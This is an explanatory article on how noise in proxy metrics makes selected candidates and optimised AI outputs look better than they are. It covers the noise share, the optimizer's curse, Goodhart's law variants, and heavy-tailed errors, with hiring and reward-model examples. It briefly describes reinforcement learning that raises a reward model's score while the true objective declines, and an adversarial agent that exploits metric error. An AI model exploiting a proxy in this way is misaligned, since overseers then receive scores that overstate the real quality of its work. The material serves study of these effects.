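# How noise in a proxy metric affects its divergence from the true objective

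## What does it mean for a metric to be partly noise?

A proxy metric is a measurable score that people optimise in place of something they want but cannot measure directly. Employers rank applicants by test results, universities judge scientists by citation counts, and AI developers train language models to score well with an automatic grader. Such a score usually tracks the goal only in part, and the rest of its variation comes from luck, quirks of the measurement, or features unrelated to the goal. People who select the highest scores therefore select partly for this irrelevant variation as well as for quality.

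Take a firm that hires on a job knowledge test. It wants people who will do the job well over several years, and this is its true objective, G. Nobody can observe G on the day of the test, so the firm ranks applicants by their scores, the proxy metric M. The error, ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the difference between the two:

M = G + ξ

An applicant who guesses well has a positive error, and a good applicant with a fever has a negative one. M and G must share a scale for the subtraction to make sense. The firm can rescale the test so that, on average, one extra unit of performance goes with one extra unit of score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from this equation and for most of their results assume that the error is independent of the objective, so an applicant's true ability gives no clue to the size or sign of the error.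 This assumption fails if, for instance, mostly weak applicants buy leaked questions. A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the independence assumption.

### Noise share and correlation

When the error ξ is independent of the objective G, the variance of the metric M is Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(ξ). The noise share s is the fraction of the metric's variance that comes from the error, s = Var(ξ) / Var(M). El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead use the noise-to-signal ratio ε, which is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the objective. The two measures are related by s = ε² / (1 + ε²).

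The correlation ρ between metric and objective follows directly. An independent error adds nothing to the covariance of M and G, which therefore equals Var(G). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

ρ = Var(G) / √(Var(G) · Var(M)) = √(1 − s) = 1 / √(1 + ε²)

A noisy metric can still correlate fairly well with the objective, because the correlation is the square root of the share of the metric's variance that comes from the objective. If half of the variance is noise, the correlation is still 0.71.

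| Noise share s | Noise-to-signal ratio ε | Correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.84 | 2.29 | 0.40 |

The hiring test belongs roughly in the last row. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.40 between job knowledge tests and job performance. The correlation is 0.42 for structured interviews, the best single predictor in the comparison, and 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which uses data from this century, reports only 0.22 for cognitive ability tests, a noise share of 0.95. Employers still have good reason to use such tests, because people with higher scores perform better on average. But a noise share above 0.8 is ordinary in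 hiring, so the error in these scores is large.

### Three meanings of "divergence"

Writers who warn that a metric diverges from its objective do not all mean the same thing.

Some mean that the metric overstates what the selection achieved. Suppose the firm's new hires average 90 on the test but perform like people who deserved 75. The 15-point difference is the proxy gap. It arises even if errors average zero over all applicants, because people with lucky errors are over-represented among the high scorers. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the drafted players will predictably be less able than the general trend suggests. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that in the extreme case, where all candidates are equally good, the top scorer is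 the candidate with the largest error.

Others mean that metric and objective stop correlating among the top candidates. Personnel psychologists know this as range restriction. Sackett and colleagues explain that a test's correlation with performance is lower in a group whose scores span a narrower range than the applicant pool, so a firm that checks its test only on the people it hired will underrate the test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation more generally, within the top fraction α of scores as α shrinks. They describe a weak Goodhart's law, where this correlation goes to zero and further optimisation is useless, and a strong one, where it turns negative and further optimisation does harm.

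In the most alarming kind of divergence, the true value falls while the metric rises. A firm with this problem would hire worse people by raising the pass mark on its hiring test. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term over-optimisation when the true objective first improves and then deteriorates as training pushes up the proxy.

These need not worsen together. If G and ξ are both normally distributed, the average true value of the selected candidates keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The proxy gap also keeps growing, and the correlation among the top candidates falls towards zero, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it falls extremely slowly. They also work out a case where G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. In that case, the correlation among the top candidates reaches exactly zero,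 and true value levels off without declining. With independent errors, true value declines only if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values are more common than any exponential decay allows.

Correcting the scores can remove the proxy gap without improving anything else. Demski and Garrabrant describe the standard correction, a Bayes estimate, which pulls each noisy score towards the average and so removes the predictable disappointment. In the normal case, every score's distance from the average shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking does not change and the firm hires the same people with more realistic expectations of them. They add that where the noise has a more distinctive shape, the corrected scores sometimes do lead to a better choice. A cruder correction would be to deduct fifty points from everyone. The metric would then understate every applicant, but if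 a higher pass mark brought in worse people before the deduction, it would still do so afterwards.

### Errors that average out and errors that return

The noise share combines all error variance into one number, but how a designer can deal with an error depends on whether it recurs when the same candidate is measured again.

Redrawn noise, such as the applicant's fever, takes a fresh random value at each measurement. Automatic graders have this noise too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested language models by having them judge the same material several times. On one benchmark, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise.

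Fixed error stays the same each time a candidate is measured, so selection can favour it and repeating the measurement will not reveal it. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. Some rewrites happen to suit those particular questions, and scoring them again on the same questions repeats the advantage. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points, and with 256 questions by 1 to 5. Using new questions for each scoring would have turned much of this fixed error into noise that is redrawn each time, so whether an error counts as fixed depends on what the second measurement repeats.

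Reward models, which are trained on people's preference judgements to score outputs, have fixed errors too. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 of them with nearly identical accuracy on familiar data. Two models from different pretraining runs still disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, and running it again will give the same wrong answer.

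Structural error is fixed and follows a pattern, because the metric omits, misweights or wrongly accepts something. A job knowledge test with no questions about working with colleagues overrates every knowledgeable person who works badly with them. AI graders are known to prefer long answers. Showing the grader two answers in both orders cancels a preference for whichever comes first, Arbuzov notes, but not the preference for length. Structural error can occur without any randomness. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless case in which the treatment with the best predicted outcome has an actual outcome of zero. People and training algorithms can also learn the pattern in structural error, which they cannot do with random error. For example, an applicant can practise for a test that leaves out half the job.

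Averaging repeated measurements reduces only the part of the error that is redrawn each time. Suppose G and ξ each have variance 1, so the noise share is 0.5, and a firm tests everyone nine times and averages the results. If all the error is redrawn, its variance falls to 1/9 and the noise share to 0.1. If all of it is fixed, the noise share stays at 0.5. If half the error variance is redrawn and half is fixed, the noise share falls to 0.36, and further tests can't bring it below one third. The three metrics would perform identically in a single round of selection based on one measurement per person.

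Adding evaluators helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In Arbuzov's model, k evaluators whose biases correlate at r remove as much bias as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Twelve evaluators with r = 0.9 therefore remove only about as much bias as 1.1 independent ones, although averaging them reduces the redrawn noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for reward models. As more reward models are averaged, the result of training on their average approaches that of training on a perfect one if their errors are unbiased, but errors that the models share persist.

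*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports on 12 language models that graded 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each. Repeated grading made each model's scores stable but not more accurate. The models' scores all correlated about equally well with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Such an offset is harmless when one model ranks all the essays, because it shifts every score equally, but it causes errors when there is a fixed pass mark or when different graders mark different students.

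### Selection pressure

How much any of these errors matters depends on selection pressure, or how hard somebody optimises the metric. For a firm, the natural measure of this pressure is the fraction of applicants it keeps. For AI systems, the simplest selection procedure is best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

Training changes the AI system itself by adjusting its policy, the rule by which it chooses outputs, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score may come from a reward model or from a verifier, an automatic checker that accepts or rejects an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes verifiers that compare a final answer with a reference from those that run the response, such as by running a program's tests. A verifier's errors cannot be independent of the objective, because it can only score a wrong answer too high or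 a right answer too low. The formula for ρ above therefore does not apply to verifiers.

To compare such different procedures, researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far an optimised distribution has moved from the original. If p is the original distribution of outputs and q is the optimised one, the KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over outputs from q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Keeping only the top fraction α of outputs gives a KL divergence of log(1/α) nats.

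Best-of-n has a formula of its own. Give each output its percentile rank u under the metric, from 0 to 1. A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this density is log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n), hence

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this comes to 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats, and it grows slowly with n. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats, in tasks such as summarisation, before the true objective began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples per answer. The comparison is loose because, at small KL, best-of-n improves more per nat than reinforcement learning does.

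*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. The bound is close when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n samples. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

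### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the usual name for trouble with proxies. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies a mechanism, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

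The regressional type is the one that concerns noise directly. In its model, the metric M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise, so choosing a high M means choosing a high error along with a high G. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact metric. It covers both redrawn noise and fixed error without a pattern.

In the extremal type, selection reaches values where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. An example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. This error is structural, and it can go unnoticed as long as nobody selects extreme values.

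The causal type does not depend on noise. It occurs when someone intervenes on the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial type, error matters indirectly, because another agent with its own goals can exploit it. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is the goal plus an error term, and the agent arranges for that error to be high in exactly the cases that benefit the agent.

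Demski and Garrabrant add that the four types of Goodhart effect tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Gentle selection therefore mainly tests a metric's noise, and a metric that has worked well under it may still have structural errors that have not yet had an effect.

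## How much of a winning score is real as the noise share grows?

When the objective G and the error ξ are independent and normally distributed, a candidate who scores d points above average has an expected true value (1 − s)d points above average, where s is the noise share.

To derive this, measure G and ξ from their averages, so that both have mean zero, and split G into a multiple of the metric and a remainder:

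G = bM + R

Choose b so that R is uncorrelated with M. This requires b = Cov(G, M) / Var(M). Since the error is independent, Cov(G, M) = Var(G), and b = Var(G) / Var(M) = 1 − s. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so R averages zero at every score, and

E[G | M = m] = (1 − s)m

The left side is the average true value of candidates who score m. If a hiring test has a noise share of 0.84, applicants who score 2 units above the mean will perform, on average, 0.32 units above it, and those who score 2 units below will perform 0.32 units below. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because the high scorers were luckier than average on the test, not because applicants change between the test and the job.

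Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive the same formula for a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their experiments use a large reward model's score, which they call the gold reward, in place of the true objective. If a second reward model's score equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise, optimising that score raises the gold reward and the noise, on average, in proportion to their variances. The formula also holds approximately for noise with any distribution, as long as the noise stays within a narrow range and the gold reward is normally distributed.

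### The best of a thousand

Now suppose a firm tests n applicants and hires the one with the highest score. Let G have variance 1, so that one unit is one standard deviation of true value. The metric then has variance 1/(1 − s). If e is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, the winner's expected score is e/√(1 − s). Multiplying by 1 − s gives the real part, and the rest is the proxy gap:

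true gain = √(1 − s) · e

proxy gap = s · e / √(1 − s)

For n = 1,000, e is about 3.24.

| Noise share s | Winner's score | True gain | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.07 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 0.84 | 8.1 | 1.30 | 6.80 |
| 0.9 | 10.2 | 1.02 | 9.22 |
| 0.99 | 32.4 | 0.32 | 32.08 |

As the noise share s approaches 1, the proxy gap grows without limit. The true gain shrinks towards zero but stays positive, so even choosing by a metric that is 99% noise beats choosing at random.

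The winner's score exceeds its true value by much more than the firm loses to noise. With a perfect metric, the firm would gain 3.24. At s = 0.1, it gains 0.17 less, and the winner's score is 0.34 too high. At s = 0.9, it gains 2.22 less, and the score is 9.22 too high. Someone who judges a metric by how far winners fall short of their scores will therefore underestimate how useful it is.

Many tests report standardised scores, but a high standardised score is no evidence that the test is good. The best of 1,000 applicants scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the test's mean, whether the test is perfect or almost all noise.

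A larger pool raises e, which raises the true gain and the gap in the same proportion. A firm can therefore make up for noise by testing more people, but the number it needs rises steeply with the noise share. Picking the best of 10 applicants with a perfect metric yields a true gain of 1.54. To match that, the firm needs about 42 applicants with a noise share of 0.5 and about a million with a noise share of 0.9.

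### The optimizer's curse

Anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate and expects to get that value will be disappointed on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the simplest example from that paper, in which three projects are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who picks that project expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With ten projects, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

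Real differences between the projects reduce the disappointment, but less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in its simulation in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, the manager picks the best one 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.21.

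The curse does not depend on normal distributions, and Ben-Haim gives a short proof. Let a be the project with the highest estimate and b the project that is truly best. Then

M_a − G_a ≥ M_a − G_b ≥ M_b − G_b

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the second holds because a has the highest estimate. The last difference is the error in b's estimate. This error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and the true values alone determine which project is b. The manager's disappointment is never smaller than this error, so the average disappointment cannot be negative.

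The proof does not require the errors to be independent of each other either, though correlation between them affects the size of the curse. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two projects are equally good, and each estimate is too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the manager then chooses a project whose estimate is too high. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen one is too high only half the time and the average disappointment is zero.

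### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler correct the scores with a Bayes estimate. When true values and noise are normally distributed, this multiplies each candidate's difference from the average by 1 − s. At s = 0.5, the winner's score shrinks from 4.58 to 2.29, which is correct on average.

The same applicant still ranks first, so the firm still gains 0.95 less than it would with a perfect metric. It could not choose better using the same scores, because if all the scores are equally noisy, a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

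Shrinkage does matter when the firm can also choose nobody. The self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied involve this choice at every step, since the system can either adopt the best-scoring rewrite of its instructions or keep the ones it has. Most rewrites do harm: after the first round, only 4 to 39% improved on the existing instructions, depending on the model and task. Let μ be the average true effect of a rewrite, G the true effect of a particular one and ξ the error in its measured gain. With independent errors, the rule that maximises the expected improvement in a single step is to adopt the best-scoring rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds

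−μ · Var(ξ) / Var(G)

Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The threshold for accepting a rewrite is then 5 × 100 / 25 = 20 points, so the system should reject a rewrite that measured 15 points better than the current instructions.

Ben-Haim objects that the whole remedy requires probability distributions the decision-maker may not have. The factor 1 − s depends on how much the candidates truly differ, which nobody has observed. Hu and Tang estimated this true variation by calculating how much noise a small set of test questions should produce and subtracting it from the observed variance of the scores. They could check the result because they had also scored every rewrite on questions not used in the selection. With 16 test questions, the winner's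 real lead over the average rewrite was 1 to 51% of its measured lead, which corresponds to noise shares between 0.49 and 0.99. The average measured lead was 5.0 points away from the real one before shrinkage and within 0.6 points afterwards.

The method's estimates from a single run were imprecise, and the normal formula was too optimistic where a few rewrites had extreme effects. The calculation also covers only noise from the choice of questions, so it would miss an error common to all of them. When Hu and Tang used the corrected estimates to decide which rewrites to adopt, the systems ended up no more accurate over whole runs than those that accepted every measured improvement.

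### When the highest score is not the best choice

The top scorer may no longer be the best choice if some candidates' scores are noisier than others'. Suppose true ability among applicants has mean 0 and variance 1. Anna scores 2.0 in a short interview whose error has variance 3, and Ben scores 1.2 in a work trial whose error has variance 0.25. The noise share is 0.75 for the interview and 0.2 for the trial, so their expected abilities are

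Anna: 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.50

Ben: 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96

The firm should hire Ben. It can't be sure he is better, because Anna's real ability could be anywhere in a wide range, but the probability is about 68%. Here shrinkage improves the choice as well as the forecast. Ben would remain the better choice with any score above 0.625.

The problem gets worse towards the top of a ranking. If half of a large pool takes the interview and the other half takes the trial, an interviewed applicant is 18 times as likely as a trial applicant to score above 3. Interviewed applicants who score above 3 have an average ability of about 1.0, compared with 2.7 for trial applicants who do. A firm that ranks everyone by raw score will therefore shortlist mostly interviewed applicants, whose scores are the less reliable measure of ability.

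Arbuzov includes several versions of this effect in a catalogue of selection errors. Small units, such as small schools, tend to appear at both the top and bottom of a ranking because averages over few cases are noisier. In an auction, a precise estimate makes a bidder less likely to win. If ten bidders estimate an item's value and one knows it exactly, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

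In these examples the noise depends on how a candidate was measured, not on how good it is. If bad candidates have the noisiest scores, the error is no longer independent of the objective, and selecting harder can produce a worse winner.

### Measuring more than once

If all the error is redrawn at each measurement, averaging k measurements divides its variance by k. The noise share becomes

s_k = s / (s + k(1 − s))

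If the noise share is 0.9 with one measurement per candidate, measuring every candidate 9 times lowers it to 0.5, and measuring every candidate 81 times lowers it to 0.1. The true gain of the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 rises from 1.02 to 2.29 and then 3.07, so the first 8 extra measurements per candidate add more than the next 72.

With a limited budget, measuring each applicant more times means measuring fewer applicants. Suppose a firm can afford about 1,000 tests, each with a noise share of 0.9. If it tests 1,000 applicants once, the expected true gain is 1.02. Testing 111 applicants nine times each raises this to 1.80. Testing 12 applicants 81 times each yields only 1.55, because the loss from the smaller pool outweighs the benefit of less noisy scores.

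These figures assume that no part of the error is fixed across repeated tests. If half the error variance is fixed and the initial noise share is 0.9, averaging any number of tests cannot bring the noise share below 0.82 or raise the true gain from 1,000 candidates above 1.38.

A different metric can remove error that repetition leaves in place. El-Mhamdi and Hoang propose averaging n metrics whose errors are independent of one another. If these errors have standard deviations σ₁ to σₙ, the standard deviation of the averaged error is

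√(σ₁² + … + σₙ²) / n

Their paper prints √n in place of n, which must be a slip, since averaging equally noisy metrics would then achieve nothing.

### Why the goal keeps improving as the correlation fades

As selection gets stricter, scores become less and less informative about differences among the selected candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, for normal variables, the correlation between metric and objective within the top fraction α of scores falls roughly as

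1 / (ε√(2 ln(1/α)))

where ε is the noise-to-signal ratio. The reason is that strict selection squeezes the scores together without doing the same to the remainder R. Suppose the cut-off lies z standard deviations above the average score. Far out in a normal tail, the scores above the cut-off have only about 1/z of the original standard deviation. The part of true value that follows the score then varies with a standard deviation of √(1 − s)/z, while R keeps its standard deviation of √s. The ratio between them is 1/(εz), and when it is small it is approximately the correlation. For small α, z is close to √(2 ln(1/α)), which gives the formula.

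Exact values for a noise share of 0.5 show how slow the decline is:

| Fraction kept | Correlation among those kept | Their average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 2.38 |
| Top millionth | 0.19 | 3.50 |

Most of the drop in correlation occurs with the first, mild selection. With a much less noisy metric, the correlation barely changes under any realistic selection pressure. At ε = 0.1, it is still about 0.7 among the top 2 candidates in 10²².

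*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* introduces the term "benign" for the case where the correlation goes to zero while the objective goes to its maximum. Its proof assumes that the objective has a larger variance than the error. This condition is unnecessary for independent errors, since (1 − s)m rises with m for any s below 1, and matters only if error and objective are negatively correlated. "Benign" describes the direction of the effect, not its size. At s = 0.9, the case is still benign although 90% of the winning score is error.

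The objective need not be normal for this to hold. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, consider an objective with any distribution between two fixed limits and add independent normal errors. The slope of expected true value against the score is then

Var(G | M = m) / Var(ξ)

A variance cannot be negative, so the expected true value never falls as the score rises. Drawing more candidates therefore never makes the best-of-n choice worse on average. In the fully normal case with Var(G) = 1, the numerator is s and the denominator is s/(1 − s), so the slope is again 1 − s.

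We can therefore learn about the errors from a decline in true value. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell as training pushed the proxy score higher. They concluded that independent normal noise could not fully explain this, and that either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect contributed.

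## When does selecting harder make the true outcome worse?

When a metric's error is independent of the true value, stricter selection can lower the true value of what it selects only if the error has a heavy tail. Two metrics with the same share of noise can therefore behave very differently under hard selection, even if they behave similarly under mild selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this with a goal that has a maximum value. Suppose applicants' ability, G, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. Each applicant's test score is their ability plus an independent error. The noise share is 0.2, so the score's correlation with ability is 0.89. The table shows the average ability of the applicants a firm keeps, for three error distributions. The power-law error exceeds a large value x with a probability proportional to x^(−2.5), the exponent used in the paper's plots of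 this case.

| Fraction kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Top millionth | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

For a firm that keeps half its applicants, the three tests work almost equally well, and at the top 10% the power-law test is slightly the best. At the top millionth, the power-law test is barely better than hiring at random.

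### Why the shape of the error matters

An applicant with ability 1 needs an error of at least m − 1 to reach a pass mark of m, while one with ability 0 needs an error of at least m. Selection favours the abler applicant only to the extent that errors of at least m are rarer than errors of at least m − 1.

With normal errors, the larger error becomes relatively rarer as the pass mark rises, so the advantage of the able applicant keeps growing. With exponential errors, the advantage stays constant. The probability that the error exceeds m − g is

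e^(−λ(m − g)) = e^(−λm) · e^(λg)

The first factor is the same for everyone, so above a pass mark of 1 the mix of abilities among those who pass no longer depends on m. In the table's example, λ is 6.93, and the best applicant is always about 1,000 times as likely to pass as the worst. Average ability stays at

1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ

which is 0.86 here. The firm reaches this plateau when it keeps the top 14%. With a noise share of 0.5, the plateau is 0.74, and it begins at the top 28%.

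The published constants for this case are wrong. A uniform variable between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, but the paper sets Var(G) to 1 when it derives λ. The correct value is λ = √12/ε, where ε is the noise-to-signal ratio. For small ε, the plateau is therefore about ε/√12, or 0.29ε, below the maximum. The paper gives this gap as ε√12, which is twelve times as large.

With power-law errors, the able applicant's advantage disappears as the pass mark rises. For the exponent in the table, the best applicant is 5.7 times as likely as the worst to clear a pass mark of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely at 10 and 1.03 times at 100. An error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99. Almost everyone who clears such a high pass mark does so because of an enormous error, which is unrelated to ability, so their average ability falls back towards 0.5.

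The same reasoning explains why the correlation between metric and objective turns negative among the selected applicants. If a power-law error with tail exponent a exceeds some large value, it exceeds it on average by a fixed proportion of that value. An applicant of ability g who clears the pass mark m therefore has an expected score of

m + (m − g)/(a − 1)

With power-law errors, the average score of applicants who pass falls as their ability g rises. For a = 2.5 and a pass mark of 10, those of ability 0 average 16.7 and those of ability 1 average 16.0. Weaker applicants need a larger error to pass, and the larger the error needed, the further a power-law error overshoots the pass mark on average. With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same whatever error was needed, so ability and score are uncorrelated among those who pass. With normal errors, the average overshoot shrinks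 as the error needed grows, so the correlation stays positive.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation can fall to about −1/2 even when the noise share is tiny. It then rises back toward zero as selection becomes extreme.

Stricter selection can still help after the correlation among those kept turns negative. In the table's power-law case, the correlation turns negative at about the top 25%, but average ability keeps rising until about the top 10%. Between those two cutoffs, applicants right at the pass mark are still weaker than the average of those above it, so raising the pass mark raises the average.

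### A rule of thumb for how hard to select

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a fraction smaller than roughly the noise-to-signal ratio, which in terms of the correlation ρ is

√(ρ⁻² − 1)

| Correlation ρ | Smallest fraction the rule allows |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.99995 | 1% |

(The paper prints 49% for the first row.) If the rule held generally, most selection would be far too strict. For example, hiring tests correlate with job performance at 0.4 or less. At those correlations the formula gives a fraction above 100%, which would mean that firms shouldn't select at all.

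The rule does not hold for normal errors, because true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter. With exponential errors, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. Even in the table's power-law case, the rule is too cautious. A firm following it would keep at least half of its applicants, but the best fraction to keep is about a tenth.

Part of the discrepancy comes from errors in the constants. The theorem behind the rule concerns the correlation at a particular pass mark, and for the exponent in the table it equates that pass mark with keeping a fraction of about 2.2ε. The theorem inverts a fraction that appears correctly in its supporting lemma, and it omits the variance of 1/12. Correcting both errors changes the fraction kept to about 0.13ε. The rule is best read as a warning that a high correlation in the whole population does not justify extreme selection.

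### When the goal has a heavy tail too

Ability had a ceiling in these examples, but many goals have none. The value of research papers or start-up companies may itself follow a power law, with a few worth more than all the others together. It then matters whether the true value or the noise has the heavier tail.

If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between the metric and the goal among the top candidates then goes to 1, so the metric tracks the goal more closely the harder one selects on it.

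According to the theorem, the correlation turns negative if the error's tail is heavier. However, the constant in the theorem has the stated sign only if the goal's tail exponent exceeds the error's by more than 1. If the difference is smaller, most top scorers still owe their scores to error, but the few who don't are so valuable that the average true value grows without limit. For example, if the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−3) for the error and x^(−3.5) for the goal, selecting harder keeps raising the average true value. If it falls as x^(−5) for the goal, selecting harder eventually gains nothing.

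True value also starts to fall at much harder selection than in the case with a ceiling. In the paper's example, ε is 1/256, so the rule of thumb would be to keep at least one candidate in 256, but true value starts to fall only when selection keeps about one in four million.

### The general condition

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a theorem that covers all these heavy-tailed cases. Suppose G and ξ are independent and

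- G has a finite mean;
- ξ is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them alone almost certainly accounts for it;
- the tail of G is lighter than the tail of ξ by more than a linear factor, so that t^p · P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

Then, as the threshold t rises,

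E[G | G + ξ ≥ t] → E[G]

Selection eventually leaves the true outcome no better than it would be without selection. For two power laws, the third condition requires the exponents to differ by more than 1, which matches the boundary above.

The proof shows that when the total is huge, the most likely explanation is an ordinary G with a huge error ξ. A huge G is much less likely than a huge error. G and ξ are also unlikely to both be fairly large, because under heavy tails one extreme value is more likely than two large ones. A very low G would require an even larger error. The error's tail is so flat at that distance that a G slightly above or below average hardly changes the probability of such a total. The distribution of G among the selected samples is therefore almost the same as in the whole population.

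A converse theorem covers light-tailed errors. If the probability that the error exceeds t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the probability that it exceeds t as t grows, and G has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the selected candidates grows without limit as selection gets harder. Neither theorem covers exponential errors, whose tails lie between the two cases.

The first theorem also determines the eventual outcome in a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve, where errors are log-normal (their logarithm is normally distributed). Their numerical calculations with a bounded goal showed true value rising, falling and then rising again to a new high, though they warned that rounding errors might have affected the result. Log-normal errors are subexponential, so even if the second rise is real, true value must eventually return to the unselected average.

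*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post with an earlier version of these proofs, shows that if a metric's errors are independent of the true value G, selecting on the metric is never worse on average than picking at random. For any given error c, passing the threshold t means that G is at least t − c, and this condition cannot lower the expected value of G. Selecting harder can therefore reduce the expected true value from its peak, but not below its starting point. "Catastrophic" here means that all of the gain is lost.

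Labels in this literature are inconsistent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" when the correlation turns negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* uses "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum, and uses "weak" for the case of a light-tailed goal with independent heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues call that same case "catastrophic".

### How soon does the decline begin?

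These theorems describe a limit that a selector with a realistic budget may never approach. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with up to 512 candidates for a uniformly distributed objective. The true value rose steadily with normal errors and levelled off with Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides. With Student-t errors, which have a bell-shaped distribution and power-law tails, they tested tail exponents from 2.5 to 6. The true value eventually fell at all six levels of correlation they tested, though higher correlation delayed and softened the decline.

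With a tail exponent ν of 30, true value rose throughout, although the same theorem applies. The gain from selection shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for an exponent of 2.5 but 0.81 for an exponent of 30. An error can therefore meet the definition of heavy-tailed without making the true outcome worse at any practical value of n.

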